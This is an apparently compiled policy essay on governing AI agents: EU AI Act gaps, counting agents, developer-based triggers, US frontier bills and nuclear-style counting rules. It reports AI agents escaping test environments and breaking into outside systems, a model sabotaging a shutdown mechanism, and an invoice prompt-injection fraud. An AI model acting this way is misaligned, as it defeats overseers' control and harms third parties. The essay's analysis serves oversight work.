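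The number of deployments is a more basic difficulty. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025, many of whom worked in other areas, such as research and robotics. The evaluation group METR had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks from agents. National authorities will share the work, and a German draft law proposed 100 posts for Germany's. Even so, regulators could examine only a tiny fraction of the agents that European businesses run. A rule on deployed agents therefore has to rely on deployers to check themselves, with inspections of a sample.

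### Fixed artifacts and many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues mainly object that the Act regulates "artifacts", meaning models and systems that someone can identify, assess at a fixed time and assign to a particular firm. An agent's risks can change after the assessment. Suppose the invoice-paying agent can only read invoices in March, gets a bank login in June, and starts negotiating prices with suppliers in September. Its classification stays the same because its purpose is still to handle invoices, even though it can now do far more damage. The authorities also get most of their information before a system goes on sale, which in this example is before the agent gets the bank login.

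This objection is convincing, but it is mostly about when the Act requires an assessment. A legislature could keep the deployed agent as the unit and require a new assessment whenever the agent gets a new credential, a new tool or a higher payment limit. These events are easy to define and usually leave a record. An agent that changes gradually as its memory fills up is a harder case, because no single event would trigger a new assessment. For such agents, Gardhouse and colleagues would have regulators continuously monitor how they behave in practice instead of relying on periodic reports. The authorities would need much more staff and technical equipment than they have.

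Their other objection is the "many-hands problem", in which so many parties contribute to an outcome that none of them knows everything that happened or is fully responsible for it. Suppose a forged invoice with hidden instructions gets the agent to pay a fraudster. The developer trained the model that followed the instructions, the supplier wrote the software that passed them on, another firm made the program that extracted the text from the PDF, and the company set the payment limit. Each has some of the logs. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident once they can establish a causal link to their system, but here each firm could honestly say it isn't sure there is one.

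The maker of the PDF program has no role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that firms supplying tools to agents are usually neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act leaves their cooperation largely to contracts. The AI Office may write standard contract terms for this, but nobody has to use them.

Responsibility for enforcement is also divided. National authorities generally supervise systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and those systems whose provider also developed the model. The AI Office would therefore supervise both the model and the rest of the system in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. For an agent that HubSpot builds on an OpenAI model, it would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the rest. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest collecting the information from all these reports in one place, such as the AI Office. This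 would help investigators when two firms each report part of an incident, but the collection would still lack any information that a toolmaker never had to report.

The many-hands problem is harder to fix than the timing problem, because better definitions don't solve it. The obvious remedy is to hold one party liable for the agent's mistakes, whoever caused them, and let that party recover the money from the others. For the invoice-paying agent, the deployer is the natural choice, since it chose the suppliers and can write contracts with them. But this works only if the victim can find out who deployed the agent.

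### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI agent improve its internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends out small open-source agents and works with the family's smart speaker. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the version of the agent recorded in the log.

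The number of agents in such a story, or in the accounts department, depends on how "agent" is defined. Suppose the company handles 2,000 invoices a month. For each invoice, a coordinating agent starts three sub-agents, one to read the invoice, one to check it and one to review the payment, and all four shut down afterwards. Two of the four roles use a cheaper model.

| What counts as one agent | Agents in a month |
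|---|---|
| Each running copy | 8,000 |
| Each group working on one invoice | 2,000 |
| Each role | 4 |
| Each underlying model | 2 |
| The whole installation | 1 |

A fee or limit per agent would be 8,000 times heavier under the top row's definition than under the bottom row's. The company could also reduce the top row's count without changing anything important, by having one copy do all four jobs or by keeping the copies running from one invoice to the next.

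Arbel and colleagues distinguish two purposes for identifying AI agents. "Thin" identity connects each of an agent's actions to the person or firm behind it. "Thick" identity separates agents from one another, so that the law can impose consequences on the agents themselves.

Thin identity doesn't require deciding how many agents there are. If all 8,000 copies act for the company, the company is responsible for what they do. The article compares this to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to find out who is behind an account. This is difficult in practice because people have reasons to hide their connection to an agent, and starting another copy of a model under a false name is far easier than stealing a person's identity. Even a careful user may prefer an untraceable agent in case something goes wrong.

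#### Sanctions for the agents themselves

The argument for thick identity starts from the limits of holding people responsible. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the employer, because the employer often couldn't have known about the attack or prevented it. Arbel and colleagues argue that users of AI agents will often be in the employer's position. An agent makes many decisions that nobody reviews, and its goals may differ from its user's. A competent agent has a reason to avoid a fine that would stop it from reaching its goal, whether or not it is conscious.

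Fining a deployed agent works only if the fine falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty breaks the law and Anna always gets the blame, Betty has no reason to stop. Punishing only one twin also fails if each is happy as long as either of them succeeds. The law has to treat them as two agents if each cares only about her own success, and as one if either's success satisfies both.

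AI copies could resemble either pair of twins. Palisade Research, which studies how AI models behave in tests, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when researchers told them that no other copy existed. This suggests that some models treat a surviving copy as a partial substitute for themselves, but a test with a dramatic prompt is limited evidence of what a model cares about.

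Rules for the deployed agent face other obstacles. An agent may combine models from several companies. Its weights, instructions and memory may all change over the years until nothing of the original is left. Researchers can't yet read an agent's goals reliably from its weights. Two copies may also behave the same way for different reasons.

Arbel and colleagues' proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that named people own but AI agents run. It could hold money and computing power, sign contracts and be sued. An agent could act for it only with a secure digital certificate, which the managing agent could share in limited form with others. Since a badly chosen partner could waste the A-corp's money, the managing agent would have a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Those that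 survived would be groups of agents with reasonably consistent goals, and the law could fine them.

The thin identity part of this proposal is fairly practical. Like Salfeld-Nebgen's hub, it makes an action valid only if it comes with the right digital proof, so a bank or supplier could refuse to deal with an agent that had none. But an agent can break into a network without showing anyone a certificate. In the FBI story, investigators would have to trace the intruder some other way, perhaps through whoever paid for its computing.

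The part about thick identity is much more speculative. Badly run A-corps could take years to fail, and they could do a lot of harm in the meantime. An A-corp with very little money would also have very little to lose, a familiar problem with shell companies. Knowing which firm is behind an agent would be enough for most of the rules governments are considering now.

### Singapore's framework for agents

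Singapore's January 2026 framework avoids most of the EU's classification problems because it covers any organisation that deploys an agent in Singapore. It advises these organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and tool access in advance, and to decide when a person must approve its actions.

| | EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | AI system | Deployed agent |
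| Trigger | A listed use or a regulated product | Deployment |
| Main addressee | Provider | Deployer |
| Force | Binding, from December 2027 | Voluntary |

The invoice-paying company would normally fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, but Singapore's framework would cover it from the first day, whether its agent paid invoices or ranked applicants. The framework also helps with the many-hands problem because it addresses the firm that combines the parts.

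Singapore's guidance can be this broad partly because it is voluntary. If Singapore fined every firm that failed to limit its agents properly, it would soon need to say which agents are too trivial to cover, and would face the same questions about thresholds and intended uses as the EU. A careful company may well get more from Singapore's approach than from the EU's, because the advice is about agents and is available now, but the advice does nothing about a careless company that ignores it.

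### When an agent counts as deployed

The incidents of 2026 involved agents that no customer was using. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes two from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as allowed under the test.

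The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office's first requests to AI companies dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

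As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open investigations of both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

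#### Release to the market or the whole life of a model

The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." On this view, it doesn't matter that the agents were being tested. Some of the Act's duties clearly begin before release. A developer has to notify the AI Office when it expects a model still in training to cross the threshold for systemic risk, which would make little sense if the Act applied only to released models.

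The opposing view is that the Act is product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act uses concepts such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service", and says experts haven't agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers on a model under test. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests. A possible answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

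The Commission's position looks stronger for the rules on models than for the rules on systems. The rules on models include the duties to notify during training and to assess and reduce systemic risk. The high-risk rules for systems depend on an intended use and don't yet apply. If the Commission brings cases over how these agents behaved, it will therefore have to rely on the law about the models inside them. The argument about market release would also be weaker for any model that was already on sale when the developer tested it.

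The developers might say that they never meant their agents to reach anyone. Gori points to a similar defence in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product unwillingly. Gori asks whether that should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the developer did to prevent the loss of control. The second approach is better for containment failures, because almost every escape from a test is unintended.

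A legislature could avoid the argument about markets by choosing a different trigger, such as an agent's first contact with a system that its developer doesn't own. This would also cover unreleased agents that a developer uses in its own business. But it would come too late for accidents like those of 2026. If a test environment is online by mistake, the first contact may be the break-in, and a duty that begins then can't require anyone to check the connection beforehand. New START dealt with a related gap by limiting both deployed and non-deployed launchers. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to contain agents from the start of testing.

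Reporting rules can also start earlier, but they only work if companies follow them. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act required.

The penalties may also need to change. The AI Office can ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, but these measures would matter much more to a company with millions of European customers than to one whose model nobody has bought. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could say it had shut the model down and was using a different one. Pandit wants regulators to specify which safeguards they can demand, possibly including a ban on internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

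## Attaching rules to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the scope of laws on the most advanced AI should depend mainly on the company developing it, and less on the properties of particular models or how people use them. They would cover any company that spends enough on AI research, and regulate its conduct as a whole. American laws have only partly adopted this approach. California and New York cover companies that have trained a large enough model, with extra duties for those with the most revenue. A House bill from July 2026 added a test of research spending.

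### The argument for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the view that safety depends less on the model itself than on the scaffold, the computing power the model runs on and the developer's own procedures. People also keep finding new ways to attack a widely used model, so a test before release can't settle whether it is safe.

Lawmakers don't yet know which properties of a model they should worry about. The two authors therefore see early regulation largely as a way to find out, and they don't want a law's coverage to depend on the answer. Suppose a law applied only to models that had shown a dangerous ability, such as deceiving their developers. A company that tested for the ability and found it would take on new duties, so developers would have a reason not to test.

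They are also skeptical of regulating uses. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, healthcare and similar services. The bill also covered small decisions that lead up to a big one, so a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

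Rules on use can also bind people who cannot prevent harm. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive, an accounts department that licensed it is unlikely to notice and may itself be deceived.

### A trigger based on spending

The paper's sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered" AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Research is covered if its goal is to train models on large, varied data so that they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better. Work on a spam filter wouldn't count. The $1 billion threshold is only an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

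Such a trigger can cover a developer that a compute threshold misses. If a company trains ten models in a year with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each, none reaches 10²⁶. At $2 per chip-hour, the ten runs would cost about $700 million, and salaries and failed experiments would easily take the total past $1 billion. Anthropic seems to be in a similar position, since most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations.

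Spending is still a proxy, so a company that wasted $2 billion on a mediocre model would be covered. The figure would also need updating, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to happen less often than with a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. Judging by bank regulation, updates would be necessary but manageable. In 2010 Congress set stricter rules for banks with more than $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the threshold for most of those rules to $250 billion.

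Banking is also the paper's main precedent. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, which works because a medicine takes years to develop and doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank changes its products constantly, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. American law therefore regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, often with stricter requirements for bigger ones. An AI developer is more like a bank, because if it changes a filter on a hosted model, every agent that uses the model is affected the same day.

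The comparison with financial supervision is a good one, but it makes the proposal look a little stronger than it is. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its likely losses, and they have a long record of bank failures to learn from. Nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI developer. Financial supervisors have also watched the wrong part of a company. The insurer AIG nearly collapsed in 2008 largely because of contracts sold by a subsidiary that its insurance regulators didn't supervise.

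Attaching rules to the company also leaves open what the company must do. The nuclear treaties bound whole governments but still had to specify what each would limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties without endorsing any. The lightest would require developers to disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and constant inspections.

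### Conduct that rules on components miss

A developer can use its best model internally for months before selling access to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using an unreleased model to trade on the financial markets. The danger depends partly on the developer's staff, its trading strategy and the other systems it connects to the model. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht supports regulating companies partly because product rules don't apply to internal use, where a developer could lose control of a model.

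The break-ins during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made this less hypothetical. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking that models be examined more before internal as well as external deployment.

Developers need to protect more than their models. If a company discovers a much cheaper way to train powerful models, a foreign government could steal the method and build its own models without copying any weights. A rule on the company can require good security without listing the secrets to protect, which matters because a precise list could show spies what to look for. The rule can also require checks on employees who might sabotage the company's safety systems.

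The paper also considers products made of several models. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each trained with too little compute to reach a threshold. Or it might own one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Separate tests could miss what the two can do together. A rule on the company covers both models, so the regulator can ask about the combination.

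It can also be unclear when a changed model becomes a new one, because developers constantly retrain, combine and re-scaffold their models. Requiring a full safety report after every small change would be unreasonable, but a rule that ignored small changes might miss an important one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would have to disclose any decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. Someone would still have to judge what is "substantial", but they could assess the danger without deciding where one model ends and the next begins.

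### Developers and agents outside the trigger

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Banking law looks at who controls a group of companies, and labour law can treat connected businesses as one employer. There are also so few companies at the frontier that people would notice if one suddenly split into $900 million pieces. This reply is persuasive, and California's SB 53 already adds an affiliate's revenue to the developer's.

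A much bigger gap is that the rules miss small companies with capable models. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model needed about $1,100 of computing for one pass through its training examples. A company with similar examples and a suitable starting model could spend little more than a millionth of the trigger amount.

The paper concedes much of this. It says a rule for large developers may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the rest. It still argues that the rule would be necessary, because the largest developers would face some dangers first and the government could learn from them. That is a reasonable defence if those developers stay ahead long enough for the government to use what it learns.

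Foreign developers of open-weight models are harder still to regulate. An American regulator could make rules for a Chinese company's business in the United States, but it couldn't inspect the company's offices in China or recall weights that people had already downloaded. The paper comes closest to addressing this problem when it discusses dangerous models that are widely available. It says strict rules on who may possess or use them might be called for, but would threaten personal liberty and probably wouldn't work without close international cooperation. It instead recommends investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. This is sensible, but it prepares for dangerous models without regulating their developers.

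The sample trigger also leaves out companies that build agents on models they didn't train. It counts only research meant to develop or train models, so a software company could spend $5 billion on scaffolds and tools for a licensed model without being covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier developers to build and control most of the widely used systems, but the agents that HubSpot's customers configure for themselves are already an exception.

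For the invoice-paying agent, a rule on the developer could require better resistance to hidden instructions, but it wouldn't set the payment limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't suggest that developer rules should replace other law, and they point out that many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. For example, nearly every American state bans sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, as Curl and Rozenshtein note, and the people who break those bans may have no research budget.

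Leicht would go further and largely stop trying to control specific outcomes, accepting some scams and other preventable harms in exchange for a transformative technology. That seems unnecessary for agents with bank logins, because a payment limit prevents some fraud without slowing AI research.

### What American laws and bills cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines two tiers of developer. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, which has to cover internal use and the security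 of unreleased weights.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same two steps and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress hasn't passed an equivalent. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the act, a June 2026 draft, could have overridden the state laws. The draft also counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this differs from the state laws. A laboratory with less revenue could have trained a frontier model without taking on a frontier developer's duties. A blog post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole",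 presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July, would partly close the gap. Its lowest tier has no revenue test, so transparency and incident-reporting duties would begin on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Roughly five companies would be in the top tier, and they would have to hire a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment. A laboratory with no revenue would apparently stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

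*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by early December. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

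| Law or bill | Unit | Trigger | Duty-holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier model and its developer | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Developer |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier model and its developer | The same as in California | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Frontier model and its developer | More than 10²⁶ operations in training; revenue and AI spending for the higher tiers | Developer |
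| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI model | Release | Developer |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier model and the work of developing it | Internal or external deployment, with some limits that apply during development | Developer |

The last column is the same in every row, so the label "developer regulation" doesn't distinguish these rules from one another. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the company's conduct as a whole. Its regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the resources that go into them, and could require human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

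The July FRONTIER Act would already have reached beyond products by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict models that a developer used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Its definition of catastrophic risk also included a model that evades its developer's control, or that commits theft or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. However, a single incident had to threaten at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. An agent's $8,400 payment to a fraudster would fall far below that threshold.

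#### Why laws combine the two tests

A compute threshold used alone covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked another draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A test of revenue or spending avoids this problem. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that Representative Scott Franklin, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, defended its tiers by saying they spare startups.

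Revenue alone would be a poor test, because it would cover supermarkets. Legislators therefore use compute to find companies that train powerful models, and money to decide how much to ask of them. These invented companies show how the combinations work:

| Company | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (July) | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot maker: $20 billion revenue, $12 billion research spending, a model above 10²⁶ | Full duties | Top tier | Covered |
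| New laboratory: no revenue, $3 billion research spending, a model above 10²⁶ | Basic duties | Lowest tier | Covered |
| Efficient developer: $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion research spending, every model below 10²⁶ | None | None | Covered |
| Agent builder: $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion spent on scaffolds for licensed models | None | None | Not covered |

The third row is the most worrying. In all these laws a company has to meet the compute threshold first, so the money test can reduce a developer's duties but can't cover a developer that the compute test missed. This hardly mattered when California passed SB 53, because people expected frontier models to keep getting bigger, but it matters a good deal after Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. Even a company that has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations may not have to produce a release report for a better model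 trained with less compute.

A simple fix would be to replace "and" with "or", so that the law covers any developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention triggers of this kind. They also suggest that one large model could bring all of a company's risky activities under the law, including work on its smaller models. Either change would probably add few companies today. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal shows how easily a law without either change could become hard to update. It relied on 10²⁶ operations alone, and the Energy Secretary could change the definition only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

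## What a counting rule for AI agents would look like

Under a counting rule, each object counts as a fixed number of the items a treaty limits, regardless of how many it actually holds. START, for example, counted every Trident D-5 missile as eight warheads. Most proposals for AI treaties would count chips or training compute, not agents. A rule that counted agents could borrow some methods from the nuclear treaties, but a missile silo was visible, slow to build and big enough for only one missile, and no part of an AI agent has all three properties.

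### Matching an agent to a missile force

Weights are the obvious counterpart of warheads, because both largely determine how much damage is possible, both are easy to hide, and the owner of either has good reasons to keep outsiders from looking closely. But a country that wanted 1,000 warheads had to build each one from scarce material, whereas anyone who holds a set of weights can copy it in seconds and send it around the world, as Koonin (2026) points out in *Regulating AI Development*, a sceptical paper from the Hoover Institution. So a set of weights is more like a warhead design than a warhead. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

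A warhead also has only one use. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a model that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design a protein in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory". (By their own account, Claude largely wrote the section this comes from, and they edited it.)

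Scaffolds resemble nuclear delivery vehicles because they carry the model's outputs to a target, and a scaffold that runs several sub-agents is a little like a MIRV, a missile with several warheads. But scaffolds are much easier to build than missiles, since a programmer can write a basic one in an afternoon. A model can also be dangerous without a scaffold. It can already explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous in a plain chat window, whereas a warhead can't reach another continent without a missile.

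Tool access resembles a launcher because the system acts on the outside world through it, and an outsider can often watch it. The main difference is that a superpower decided for itself when to fire, while the invoice-paying company needs its bank's cooperation for every payment, which helps the regulator. The number of logins would still be a poor measure of the number of agents, because a thousand agents can share one login.

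Data centres are the best match for silos in terms of visibility. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six resources that AI depends on: chips, data, algorithms, staff, electricity and water. Only high-end AI chips are both fairly specialised and physically large in the quantities frontier developers use. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has too many other uses.

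Unlike a silo, which held one missile, a data centre can run many different models at once. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and each can run 20 copies of an agent. A limit of 10,000 chips would then hold the owner to 200,000 copies. If better software lets each chip run 80, the owner can have 800,000, and satellite images would show no change. MIRVs weakened SALT I's limit on launchers in the same way, by letting one missile carry several warheads.

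### One model, three scaffolds and 1,000 copies

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer licenses one model, and 1,000 copies of it run at the same time. They use three scaffolds: a chat window, an office scaffold that asks a person to approve payments, and a multi-agent scaffold that works without approval. Some copies can only read information, while others can also make payments. A tester has attacked each combination of scaffold and tool access and recorded the largest loss one copy could cause in a day.

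| Scaffold and tool access | Copies | Largest loss per copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window, read only | 600 | $1,000 | $600,000 |
| Chat window, payments | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Office, read only | 200 | $2,000 | $400,000 |
| Office, payments | 100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Multi-agent, read only | 60 | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| Multi-agent, payments | 20 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| All copies | 1,000 | | $3,000,000 |

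A regulator that counts weights gets one. Counting configurations, meaning combinations of scaffold and tool access, gives six, and counting copies gives 1,000. None of these numbers follows the possible loss very well when something changes:

| Change from the starting position | Weights | Configurations | Copies | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 1,000 | $3.0 million |
| A customer starts 100 more multi-agent copies that can pay | 1 | 6 | 1,100 | $8.0 million |
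| All 60 read-only multi-agent copies get payment logins | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | $5.7 million |
| A customer trains an adapter for the 20 chat copies that can pay, and they behave as before | 2 | 6 | 1,000 | $3.0 million |

The count of weights changes only in the last row, where the danger stays the same. The count of configurations falls in the third row, although the possible loss nearly doubles. Counting copies works slightly better, but the count rises by only 10 percent in the second row while the possible loss more than doubles, and a customer can reduce the count by having one copy do several jobs. A useful count would have to multiply each copy by a measure of what it can do, as START multiplied launchers by warheads.

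### A type rule for agents

SALT II avoided looking inside silos by classifying every missile of a type according to the most dangerous way its owner had tested it. A similar rule for agents could have three steps:

1. If any test of a model, in any scaffold and with any tools, shows a certain level of danger, the model has that level.
2. Every running copy of the model counts at that level, including copies that a customer has fine-tuned.
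3. A copy counts at a lower level only if an outsider can confirm a difference that prevents it from doing the same harm.

In the example, the worst result was a loss of $50,000. Without the third step, all 1,000 copies would count at that level, so a read-only chat window that answers cooking questions would count the same as an agent that moves money without asking for approval. The total would be $50 million, almost 17 times the loss the tester found. The 600 read-only chat windows would make up $30 million of that, though together they could cause only $600,000 in losses.

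An advantage of the rule is that the regulator needs only the worst test result and the number of copies, so nobody has to inspect a customer's scaffold or keep up with its updates.

But under SALT II the Soviet Union faced the consequences of its own missile tests, whereas the cooking site has no say in who tests the model or how. If a researcher abroad builds a scaffold that gets the same model to lose $200,000, the site's count immediately quadruples even though the site has changed nothing. A site that paid fees according to its count would probably move to a weaker model, which might be what the legislature wanted but would be hard to explain to the site's owner.

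The developer would also have a strong reason not to test its model in good scaffolds, because one bad result would apply to all its customers. START dealt with a similar problem by setting minimum warhead counts based on the weight a missile could deliver. An agent rule could base its minimum on a general capability score. Until outside testers had tried a new model in several scaffolds, the rule would treat it as at least as dangerous as tested models with similar scores. Hiding general capability would be costly for a developer, since customers pay for it.

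#### What could earn an exemption

Whether the rule is tolerable depends on the third step. Hatz describes a study of the INF Treaty in which the researcher Hickey argues that verification depends on making permitted and restricted systems technically distinguishable. SALT II did this for aircraft by exempting those that differed visibly from restricted ones in ways that affected what they could do.

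A line in the system prompt that forbids payments doesn't change what an agent can do, just as a coat of paint doesn't change what a bomber can carry. Removing the payment tool from the scaffold does, but the customer can put it back in minutes without anyone noticing. Better evidence that the agent can't make payments would come from someone other than the customer. For example, the bank could confirm that it has given these agents no payment credential, or the developer could use its own servers to block tool requests from the customer's account.

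If all 860 read-only copies qualified, each would count at $5,000, the worst read-only result, or $4.3 million together. The other 140 would still count at $50,000 each, or $7 million together. The total would fall from $50 million to $11.3 million, less than four times the tested loss.

The customer might still have an account at another bank. Proving that one credential has a limit is much easier than proving that no other credential exists. The regulator would have to make customers declare all their accounts and then check a sample, as New START's inspectors did with missiles.

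This exemption would be a mistake for harms that need only text. If the tester found that the model could help design a pathogen, a chat window with no bank login might be as dangerous as the multi-agent scaffold. A type rule suits this kind of harm better than harms that depend on what an agent can access, because nearly every copy has the dangerous ability and the rule therefore over-counts much less.

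### Trying the treaty evasions on each unit

The methods states have used to get around nuclear limits would also work against most AI rules, often faster. The table shows how three of them would apply to each unit a rule could name.

| Unit | Growth in what the rule doesn't count | A convenient test | A change that is easy to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | More copies, better scaffolds, more time to think | Test the model in a weak scaffold | Train the model to refuse, then retrain it |
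| Scaffold | A stronger model in the same scaffold | Submit a version that asks for approval | Switch off the approval step |
| Tool access | More agents on the same login | Show the inspector a login with a low limit | Raise the limit afterwards |
| Deployed agent | New tasks and a longer memory | Test it on simple invoices | Remove the bank login until after the assessment |
| Developer | Spending on scaffolds instead of training | Book research as product development | Move a project to a partner and buy it back |
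| Data centre | Faster chips and more efficient software | Run ordinary jobs during the inspection | Switch chips from weather forecasts to training |

Growth in what a rule doesn't count is an especially serious problem for limits on training compute. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that such a cap would not pause AI development, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that pace held for seven years, the time between SALT I and SALT II, a training run at a fixed limit would achieve what once took about 650 times as much compute. Language models may improve at a different pace, but negotiators couldn't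 leave the limit unchanged for seven years.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, distinguishes three ways to get round a compute limit that call for different responses. If a developer hides a cluster of chips, inspectors have to find it. If a developer splits a training run among several firms or countries, inspectors may see every part and still fail to add them up. More efficient training breaks no rule, so better inspections won't prevent it.

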